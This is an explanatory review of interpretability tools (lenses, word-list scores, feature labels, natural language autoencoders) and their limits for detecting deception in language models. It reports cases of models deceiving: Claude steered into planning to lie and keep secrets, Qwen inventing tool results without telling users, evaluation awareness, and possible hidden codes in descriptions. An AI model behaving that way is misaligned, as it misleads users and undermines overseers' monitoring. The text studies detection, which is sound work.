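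Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" direction could change its answer to Beijing even if the model doesn't use "France" as an intermediate step. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may overlap, because both relate to France, so the swap could work by removing some "Paris" and adding some "Beijing". Alternatively, the model may combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without ever identifying the country.

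Swapping the intermediate concept, here the country, took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly. If either explanation were right, both swaps should work at about the same layers. The gap suggests that the model generally identifies the country first and uses it to find the capital. Since the figure is a median, overlap could still explain the result on some questions.

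The researchers also ran the test with vectors they had found without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept. Swapping the lens part of these vectors changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and this fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions.

A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present in the hidden state.

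A concept can appear in a readout even when the model isn't using it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish, and the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in four different tasks. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. So finding "Spanish" in a readout doesn't show which of these tasks depends on it.

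A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. To continue a text with lines of even width, a model has to track how long each line is. No numbers appeared in the readout while the model did this, and swapping number directions did not change where it broke the line. When asked how long the line was, the model answered correctly, and numbers appeared in the readout. These experiments didn't involve deception, but they are a reason not to treat the absence of "deceive" from a readout as evidence of honesty.

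### Words that come from the lens

Early layers often produce very common tokens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of the model Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the model's final predictions. About 80% of the common tokens that ranked top at the first layer were no longer top at the last.

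Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them as it takes in more context. But a lens trained to predict the model's output also does best by returning a common word when the hidden state contains little useful information, so the readout would look much the same whether the common word came from the model or the lens.

They have better evidence about later layers. On multiple-choice questions, the lens suggested that the model first gathers the possible answers (A, B, C and D) and then chooses between them. To test this without the lens, they took a hidden state from a question with the possible answers "positive" and "negative" and copied it into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. The change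 came at about the depth the lens had indicated.

The vocabulary also limits what a readout can contain. The standard Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so a concept without a single-token name can appear only through related words. This makes some failures hard to interpret. For example, number words worked poorly in the swap experiments, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the lens directions or represents them in a form that doesn't match the tokens for number words.

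### Do multilingual models "think in English"?

The four readings matter in a long-running debate about whether language models work in English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, a family of models trained on text that was about 90% English. Given four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word such as "fleur" (flower), the model correctly output "花", but in the middle layers the logit lens returned the English word "flower".

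The largest model has 80 layers. Through layer 40, the lens gave nearly equal probability to every token. English words dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese words dominated only in the last ten layers. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, to compare the two directly. They avoided the tuned lens because it would have hidden any intermediate use of English.

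Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They rejected another account that might explain these results, in which the model translates the question into English, solves it and translates the answer back. They measured how closely the hidden states lined up with the token vectors as a whole, and the alignment stayed low until about layer 70. Until then, much of each state pointed in directions that the logit lens can't read.

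The highest-scoring token can be English even when the hidden state doesn't encode a language. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is the strength of the concept "flower", and the second is positive for Chinese and negative for English. The row of $W_U$ for "flower" is (0.9, −0.4) and the row for "花" is (0.5, 0.9). A state that contains only the concept, (2, 0), scores 1.8 for "flower" and 1.0 for "花". If a later layer adds Chinese as the output language, the state becomes (2, 2), which scores 1.0 for "flower" and 2.8 for "花".

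A token's score also depends on the length of its row. In the largest Llama-2 model, the rows have an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23. A row one standard deviation longer than average gets scores about 15% larger at the same angle to the hidden state. If the rows for English tokens tend to be longer, English words will rank higher for that reason alone. Comparing angles instead of logits would remove this effect.

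#### Other tools give other answers

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a statistical model to the same hidden states. The statistical model assigns each state to the language whose typical states it most resembles. The logit lens gave by far the most weight to English, while the other two tools favoured the languages of the task. But neither of those two is neutral, because the tuned lens is biased towards the language of the output and the statistical model learned its categories from texts in each input language.

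Tokens that look English may not be English. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, had a Llama-2 model rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In the middle layers, the logit lens returned "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell out the word's pronunciation in Latin letters. A researcher who counted every Latin-script token as English would have misclassified these. Script can also fail to distinguish Japanese from Chinese because the two share so many characters. For this reason, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, counts tokens only as English or non-English. It also describes logit-lens results as suggestive, not causal.

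The text used to fit a lens can change the language of its readouts. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese, then applied both to the same hidden states. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned "伦敦", the Chinese name for London. Over 80 prompts, the two lenses had different top tokens 51–80% of the time in Qwen3.5-9B, depending on the layer, and 64–100% of the time in Ministral-3-8B. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language had different top tokens only 1–10% of the time in Ministral.

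To find out whether the two lenses had anything in common, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of $W_U$. It rewrites the row for each token $v$ as an average row $\mu$, plus a few shared features $d_i$ with weights $z_{v,i}$, plus a leftover $r_v$. The token's logit then splits into matching parts, where $\tilde h$ is the state after the lens has translated it:

$$\text{logit}_v = \tilde h \cdot \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,(\tilde h \cdot d_i) + \tilde h \cdot r_v$$

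The rows for "London" and "伦敦" can share a feature, and in this example the same feature contributed most to both scores. Across all prompts in Qwen, the largest feature was the same under both lenses 26–75% of the time, depending on the layer. When the top tokens differed, the largest feature was the same 44% of the time in Qwen and 60–61% in Ministral. An earlier summary on the Hugging Face page for *Sparse Readout Prism* reported a match on 77 of 80 prompts, but the current paper omits that figure and reports weaker results.

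A match on the largest feature is only modest evidence, because it usually took at least 65 features to account for 80% of a score. The full sets of contributions, which are more informative, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, compared with less than 0.10 for unrelated concepts and 0.98–0.99 for lenses fitted in the same language. So the two lenses pick up much of the same content, but the language of the fitting text still affects the contributions. The features aren't entirely independent of language either, because their training used English passages to decide which rows mattered most.

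This problem affects the Jacobian and tuned lenses. It can't explain the original Llama-2 result, which used the logit lens, because that lens isn't fitted on any text. The bias in that result likely comes from the hidden states and $W_U$, which are both shaped by training on mostly English text.

#### What interventions add

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this by copying hidden states between prompts. The first prompt asked a Llama-2 model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers 0–11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12–16, it wrote "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers it wrote "book" in Italian.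 The language and the concept could therefore change separately.

Averaging the hidden states for one concept across several languages improved the model's translation of that concept. If each language had its own code for the concept, averaging should have made the translation worse. The improvement is strong evidence that the model represents concepts in a form that languages share.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a separate signal for English in Gemma 3 4B. They copied hidden states from prompts the model translated well into prompts it translated badly. When the successful prompt asked for English, the output switched to English from layers 15–16. This happened whether the copied state came from the same sentence, another sentence or an average of many. The sentence's content carried over only from layer 17. Since these prompts asked for English,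 the switch doesn't by itself prove that English is the default. The choice of a particular non-English language settled only around layer 24, later than the content. In Llama-2, the output language was in place before the concept, so the order may depend on the model or the task.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing the directions for these words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long", so the model was using the original directions to answer in Chinese. But the experiment doesn't show that the directions are English, since a lens fitted on Chinese text might have labeled them with Chinese words.

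The evidence best fits the view that these models largely work with concepts shared across languages, and that these concepts lie closer to English in models trained mostly on English. It doesn't show that the models think in English, because whether a concept is read out as an English word depends partly on the lens.

#### Does a readout have a right answer?

Bayazit and colleagues note that they can't say which of their three tools is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. Some other readouts can be checked. We can compare a prediction of what the model will write next with its output, and we can test whether the answer depends on a direction by intervening on that direction. But the question of which language a vector is in may have no answer beyond what each tool measures.

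Tests with known intermediate words fall in between. The person who writes the spider question knows that a human would think of a spider, but the model might take a shortcut. The swap from "spider" to "ant" makes it reasonable to say that the model did not take one.

### Turning a readout into a score

An auditor who wants to check thousands of hidden states can't read every list of tokens. A word-list score reduces each readout to one number. It needs a list of target words, $A$, and a list of control words, $B$, that are about as common. The score starts as the average logit of the target words minus the average logit of the control words:

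$$s(h) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \text{logit}_a(h) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \text{logit}_b(h)$$

Then the auditor calculates the same difference on neutral text, at the same layer, and uses its mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ to standardise the result:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{s(h) - m}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the target words "lie", "deceive" and "trick" have logits of 4, 2.5 and 2.5, which average 3, and three control words have logits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which average 1. The difference is 2. If the difference on neutral text has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is (2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3, meaning the difference is three standard deviations above the neutral-text mean. The control words need to be about as common as the target words because common words get higher logits at some layers, whatever the text is about.

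Because logits are dot products, the difference between the two averages is one too:

$$s(h) = \tilde h \cdot (\bar w_A - \bar w_B)$$

Here $\bar w_A$ and $\bar w_B$ are the average rows for the two lists. A word-list score is therefore a score along a direction that the auditor chose by writing down words. Researchers did something similar with older word vectors when they subtracted the average vector for words such as "poor" from the average for words such as "rich" and placed other words along the resulting axis.

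He et al. call this kind of score a group contrast. One of their contrasts compares words for declining to answer with words for giving an answer, which is close to a measure of uncertainty. They used it to test how well their features reproduce a model's scores, and the reproduced score had the same sign as the model's 88.8% of the time. This result doesn't show whether the score predicts when a model will decline to answer.

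Studies of multilingual models usually add up probabilities instead of averaging logits. Dumas and colleagues do this for all the words for a concept in a language, so "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all count as French for "shop". *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and uses a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

Averaging the logits of the listed words and adding up their probabilities can rank two states in opposite orders. Suppose three target words have logits of 8, 0 and 0 in one state and 3, 3 and 3 in another. The second state has the higher average, 3 against about 2.7, but the first has a summed probability about 50 times higher, because probabilities grow exponentially with logits. This assumes that the rest of the vocabulary contributes equally to the softmax total in both states and makes up nearly all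 of it. Adding probabilities is suited to testing whether the next word is on the list, while averaging logits is better for finding states that lean towards the whole list.

### How word lists go wrong

#### One word, several meanings

Because "lie" has one row for all its meanings, an innocent text can get a high score. In a text about going to bed, "lie" might have a logit of 12, and "deceive" and "trick" logits of 1. The target average is then about 4.7. With the same control words and neutral text as before, the score is about 6.3, twice that of the first example. Leaving out each word in turn can show that a high score depends on one word. If the neutral mean and standard deviation stay the same, removing "lie" lowers the bedtime score to −1 but the first example's score only to 2.

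Hidden states often contain the information needed to tell an ambiguous word's meanings apart. He et al. split the scores of 20 such words into contributions from their features. In Qwen3.5-2B, eight features per meaning were enough to identify the intended meaning in new sentences with 89.9% accuracy, averaged over the meanings. A word-list score loses this information because it adds all the contributions together.

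#### Words that aren't single tokens

A tokenizer might split "misrepresentation" into "mis", "represent" and "ation". Scoring the first piece would also count "mistake" and "misprint". If split words are left out, the remaining words tend to be short and common, like "lie" and "trick", and often have several meanings.

Tokenization can affect lists in other languages more. In the Llama-2 study, all the chosen Chinese words were single tokens, but only 13% of the Russian ones were. Gurgurov and colleagues report that some newer tokenizers split Devanagari characters into bytes, which makes the readouts fragmentary. A list that works for one model may therefore need to be rebuilt for another, even in the same language.

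#### The choice of list

Suppose a model is helping to plan a surprise party. In one hidden state, "secret" has a logit of 5, "hide" 4, "trick" 1, and "lie" and "deceive" 0. Using the controls and neutral text from before, an auditor who lists "secret", "hide" and "trick" gets a score of about 3.7, while one who lists "lie", "deceive" and "trick" gets about −2.3. Either list could reasonably be called "deception". Auditors should therefore choose the list before they look at the results, and report how much the score changes with other sensible lists.

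Choosing words after seeing the results makes a pattern look stronger. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to describe its stream of consciousness and counted how often each word appeared in the top ten across positions and layers. "Thinking" appeared 58% of the time, "thoughts" 23%, "feeling" 17% and "conscious" 7%. These were among the 20 words that had increased most compared with other prompts, so their increase would probably be smaller on new prompts. When the researchers removed the strongest lens directions at each position, the model used much less of the language of experience, which is separate evidence that this kind of content mattered.

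The score also depends on the choice of lens. He et al. suggest testing whether apparent signs that a model knows it is being evaluated depend on how often the text used to fit the lens discusses oversight. An auditor could test deception scores the same way, by fitting one lens on text with many stories about fraud and another on text with very few, then comparing their scores for the same hidden states.

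#### The subject of the text

A news story about fraud will probably raise the logits of "lie", "deceive" and "trick", whether the model is summarising the story honestly or inventing a fraud of its own. Control words matched for frequency, such as "window" and "carry", don't fix this because they have nothing to do with fraud. Control words from the same subject, such as "court" and "investor", would remove some of the effect but still wouldn't distinguish writing about deception from deceiving someone.

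For a better test, the auditor could collect honest and deceptive replies to the same questions about fraud, so that the subject stays the same, and see whether the score separates them. The score would also have to separate them better than a count of deception words in the text does, since otherwise the auditor wouldn't need the hidden states.

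## How a direction gets its label

A word-list score turns words into a direction. More often, researchers already have a direction, perhaps one of millions from a sparse autoencoder, and need words for it. The label "deception" could mean several different things: that the direction is active on texts about deception, that it makes the model write words like "lie", that it separates false answers from true ones in a particular dataset, or that a second model wrote "deception" when given the vector.

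### From the texts that activate it

Most feature labels are based on the inputs that activate the feature. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records how active the feature is at each token, and collects the passages where it is most active. A person or a language model then reads these passages and writes down what they have in common, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms". Labelling by a language model is called automatic labelling. Each layer has tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts labels of this kind for open models.

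The label "coffee" means that the feature is most active on texts about coffee. It may also activate more weakly on texts about something else. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that nearly all of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge, but some weaker ones were on references to other bridges and tourist attractions. The label also doesn't describe how the feature affects the model's output, because whoever wrote it saw only inputs.

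### How labels are scored

The usual test of a label is how well it predicts activations. Given only the label and some new passages, a language model predicts how active the feature will be at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 8 and the predictions are 0, 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is about 0.94. In a simpler test, the language model uses the label to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

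Researchers at OpenAI introduced the first test in 2023, for individual neurons in GPT-2. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the researchers noted that the test can't distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something correlated with it. If every passage about fraud in the test data came from a court report, "fraud" and "court reports" would score equally well, but one of them would fail on other data.

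A label can also score well when its feature misses most of the passages the label describes. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 passages involve deception, and a feature is active on 20 passages, 19 of which involve deception. Its precision, the share of its active passages that fit the label, is 95%. Its recall, the share of fitting passages on which it is active, is only 9.5%. The label "deception" would still separate active passages well from randomly chosen inactive ones, since few of the inactive ones involve deception. An auditor who sees the feature active can be fairly sure the passage involves deception. But if the feature is inactive, the chance of deception falls only from 2% to 1.8%.

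Templeton and colleagues measured specificity, their equivalent of precision. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, and it rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the labels. They chose these features because their meanings were straightforward, so the result is weak evidence about the average feature. They found recall harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they gave the model they were studying the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in each language.

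Some concepts have no feature in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working features. A dictionary might therefore lack a feature for an unusual kind of deception even if the model represents it.

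Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to reward precision and recall together. They took their labels from the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and scored each feature as a detector of each tag:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{2\,\text{TPR} + k\,\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}}$$

TPR is the recall, FNR is one minus the recall, and FPR is the share of posts without the tag on which the feature is active. The formula gives the standard F1 score when $k$ is the number of posts without the tag divided by the number with it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead fixed $k$ at 999, which penalises false alarms heavily.

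With this setting, the deception feature above scores 0.16. A feature that is active on 180 of the 200 deceptive passages and on 100 others scores 0.15, even though it catches more than nine times as many deceptive passages. Their standard F1 scores are 0.17 and 0.75, respectively. Jørgensen and Hansen chose their setting because it gave labels that matched what the features did when used for steering. A feature used for steering doesn't need to catch every case, but one used to monitor for deception does.

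Features selected this way steered Gemma-2-9B much better than random features with Neuronpedia labels. The selected features also did better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from picking better features.

### A replication with open models

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) tested whether the Claude 3 Sonnet results would hold up on Llama 3.1 8B, a much-studied open model. It used 32 public sparse autoencoders, one for each layer, with about 32,000 features each. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

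The basic results held. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as the test sentences became more closely related to coffee. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but when the researchers amplified the feature, the model completed it with coffee.

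Other labels failed simple checks:

- "References to coffee", in layer 29, was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote words such as "casket".
- "References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on the exposure settings of a camera.
- "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison".
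- "References to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

In the first two cases, a reader could easily have written the same label after seeing only the top passages. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin", so the top passages may well have been about coffee.

Comparing two features' labels didn't reliably show whether the features were similar. Layer 18 had five features with coffee in their labels. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label and measured how active all five features were on them. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five sets of terms. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but were active on different words and had different effects when used for steering.

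The researchers picked these examples by hand and tested them on short texts, so we can't estimate from the study what share of labels are wrong. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find are a concern if people want to use the labels for safety. That is a good reason to check any label before relying on it, but it isn't evidence that most labels are bad. A better labelling model that was also given weak activations and near misses such as "coffin" would probably have avoided some of these mistakes.

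### From the tokens it promotes

A researcher can also apply the logit lens to a feature's direction and read the top tokens. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the top tokens include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold". A label such as "cold" then means that adding the direction raises these tokens' scores, provided the later layers don't change its effect.

The output label can differ from the input label because the feature's direction, $d_i$, doesn't determine when the feature is active. A second vector, $e_i$, does that:

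$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is a constant. Some autoencoders use a cut-off other than zero. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares both vectors with the vocabulary. The dot product of $e_i$ with a token's embedding shows whether that token tends to activate the feature, and the dot product of the normalised $d_i$ with the token's column of $W_U$ shows whether the feature promotes it. For example, a feature could activate on "Barack" and promote "Obama".

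Steering can reveal a larger difference between a feature's input label and its effect on the output. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has the input label "internal conflicts and dilemmas", based on passages such as "Wow, I am so torn." Templeton and colleagues noticed that it was active in a conversation where a user asked the model to forget a word. The model can't do this, but it normally replies that it has. When the researchers clamped the feature, fixing it at twice its maximum activation while the model ran, the reply included the word and an explanation that the model couldn't forget it. Based on this output, "admitting the truth" would be a better label than "dilemmas", but one prompt isn't enough to show that the feature generally has this effect.

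#### How many features have a clear output label?

Liu and Deng checked this for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, without using a labelling model or any text. A feature passed if its top ten tokens were spelled similarly and had similar vectors, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. They set each cut-off at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

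On average, about 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama, almost none passed in the first layers and more than half passed in the last. Liu and Deng applied a similar test to the tokens that activate a feature and found the opposite pattern in Llama, where many features passed in the early layers and almost none passed after the first third of the model. An early Llama feature may therefore have a clear input label and a meaningless list of output tokens.

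The percentages depend on the cut-offs, but the pattern across layers changed little when the researchers moved the output cut-offs. The spelling test can also reject some meaningful features, such as one that promotes "lie", "fraud" and "trick", because the words are spelled so differently.

To test whether the token lists reflect real effects, Liu and Deng set features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama to zero on the passages that activated those features most. They paired each feature that had passed with one from the same layer that had failed. The score of the passing feature's top token changed more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits for features that passed and 0.02 to 0.13 for those that failed.

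Some features mainly affect where the next layer's attention goes. Liu and Deng identified features that make a position attend to a few specific things. Removing one of these changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature, by the median in each test. A list of promoted words would miss this effect. For example, a feature could matter for deception by directing attention to what the user doesn't know, without promoting any word related to deception.

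Output tokens can also improve input labels. According to Liu and Deng, the earlier paper *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2025) gave the tokens a feature promotes to the language model that writes the labels. It left out the tokens that activate the feature because including them lowered its scores. The Llama results suggest that leaving them out loses information about early layers.

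### The deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known labels related to deception date from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published features from Claude 3 Sonnet with labels such as "treacherous turns", "biding time / hiding strength", "influence / manipulation" and "secrecy or discreetness". In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed.

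The activating passages the researchers show for "treacherous turns" are about people and companies. In one, a buyer changes the terms after a deal is complete. In another, a company attracts users with promises and adds advertisements once it dominates the market. These passages fit that label, but "betrayal after gaining the upper hand" would fit them equally well and sound much less alarming in a report about an AI. The researchers also trained the dictionaries on text without conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

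Steering experiments supported some of the labels. Clamping the secrecy feature at five times its maximum activation made Claude plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty made it answer truthfully in a conversation about forgetting a word.

Templeton and colleagues claimed that the safety-related features were active on the topics in their labels and affected the model's output in matching ways. They did not claim that the features showed Claude to be deceptive. The human writing used to train models includes many stories about betrayal, and Templeton and colleagues distinguished knowledge of lies from the ability to lie and from actual lying. They also wrote that their work did not show that any of the features were useful for safety, and that the more interesting question was when the features become active. Later researchers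 have tested whether such features are active when a model lies without being steered.

### From a contrast between two datasets

A researcher can also choose the name first. To get a "deception direction", she fits a linear probe to hidden states from deceptive and honest replies, or subtracts the honest average from the deceptive one. The name describes how she chose the examples, so it establishes only that the direction points from the honest set towards the deceptive one. The direction will also include anything else that differs between the two sets.

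Suppose the first number in a hidden state tracks whether a reply is false and the second tracks its length. If the honest replies average (0, 2) and the deceptive ones average (1, 5), subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives the direction (1, 3), which mostly measures length. Scored by its dot product with this direction, a long honest reply at (0, 6) gets 18 and a short lie at (1, 1) gets 4. If the researcher had matched the replies for length, the direction would have been (1, 0), and the lie would have scored higher than the honest reply.

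This method has an advantage over input labels because others can inspect the examples, and the researcher can use matching to remove differences between the sets, though only those she has thought of. If the sets differ in length, a fitted probe can sometimes learn to ignore that difference, provided length varies enough within each set, but a difference of averages always includes it.

Very small datasets make the problem worse, because with one or two examples on each side, incidental details of wording are unlikely to average out. Templeton and colleagues built difference directions from the same few examples they had used to find some of their features. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as expected, even where the corresponding feature worked. They don't take this as evidence against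 the method in general.

Even if a direction comes from a well-matched contrast, its label may not apply to new kinds of data. Deception probes, for example, have repeatedly had problems with accuracy on such data.

### From a model that writes descriptions

The newest method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses a language model trained to describe hidden states in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Earlier methods of this kind trained models to answer questions about hidden states, which required examples with known answers. An NLA needs no such examples during its main training.

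An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original hidden state. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average}\;\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

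AR, the reconstructor, learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During the main training, a penalty also kept the verbalizer's writing close to this starting style.

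The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average hidden state and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. This fraction was about 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6–0.8 for the finished NLAs on three Claude models.

An NLA describes one hidden state, whereas the other methods label a direction that applies to many hidden states. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) applies a related approach to directions. A trained model is given a feature's direction, but no texts that activate the feature, and writes a label.

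#### Checks on the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. In one test, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the description's rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time.

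In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. This is strong evidence for these descriptions because they led to a prediction that the researchers could check without the NLA.

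The researchers also measured how often the model mentioned being evaluated. It did so more often in test transcripts than in real use, and tended to do so less when they made the test prompts more realistic. Steering the model towards a direction for being tested made these mentions more common, and steering away from it made them rarer. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they argue that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same results as a belief that "I am being tested", so the experiments don't settle which description is right.

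#### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. In one example from Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another description, for a passage about Korean historical records, had the right subject but named a source that the passage never mentioned.

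Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they described a text's general theme rather than specifics, and when they were repeated at several nearby tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this test can't reliably identify individual errors. False claims were about equally common throughout training. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods.

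These error rates apply to claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's reasoning may have higher or lower error rates, and there is usually no way to tell which.

Šekrst and Geld explain that a false description can still earn a high reward if it identifies the hidden state. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "the model is planning to deceive" when the model was reading a contract. The reconstructor could learn to turn that sentence into a contract-reading state, and the reconstruction would be as good as one from a true description. The training on summaries makes this less likely because both copies start out using words in their ordinary meanings, but the loss doesn't correct such an error once it appears.

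Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code based on word choice or order. These tests wouldn't detect the error in the contract example, because the false claim "planning to deceive" keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased, moved or translated. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found this kind of error in an artificial setting where the true content was known. The two copies consistently came to rely on false statements for reconstruction. How common this is in NLAs for large models is unknown.

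#### More training doesn't always help

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers for NLAs on the open model Qwen3-8B. Every score improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at showing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a passage was written.

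To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded verifiably true statements and penalised verifiably false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear loss was that the NLA became less likely to detect concepts they had added by steering. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward also can't correct claims about the model's reasoning that nobody can verify.

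#### Descriptions that mention deception

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492. NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at earlier tokens. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features contribute to an output, supported the view that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on its own answer more than on the tool's.

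Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen office tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without telling the user. Some descriptions of its hidden states contained phrases such as "mock license records", which the researchers counted as a sign that the model knew it was being untruthful. Even if such a phrase is accurate, it shows only that the model represented the records as made up, not that it was trying to make the user believe they were real.

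## What would count as deception

To check whether a "deception" label is right, a researcher needs replies she knows are deceptive and others she knows are honest. These are hard to get because people use "deception" for several different things, some of which depend on what a model believes and wants.

### Kinds of deception

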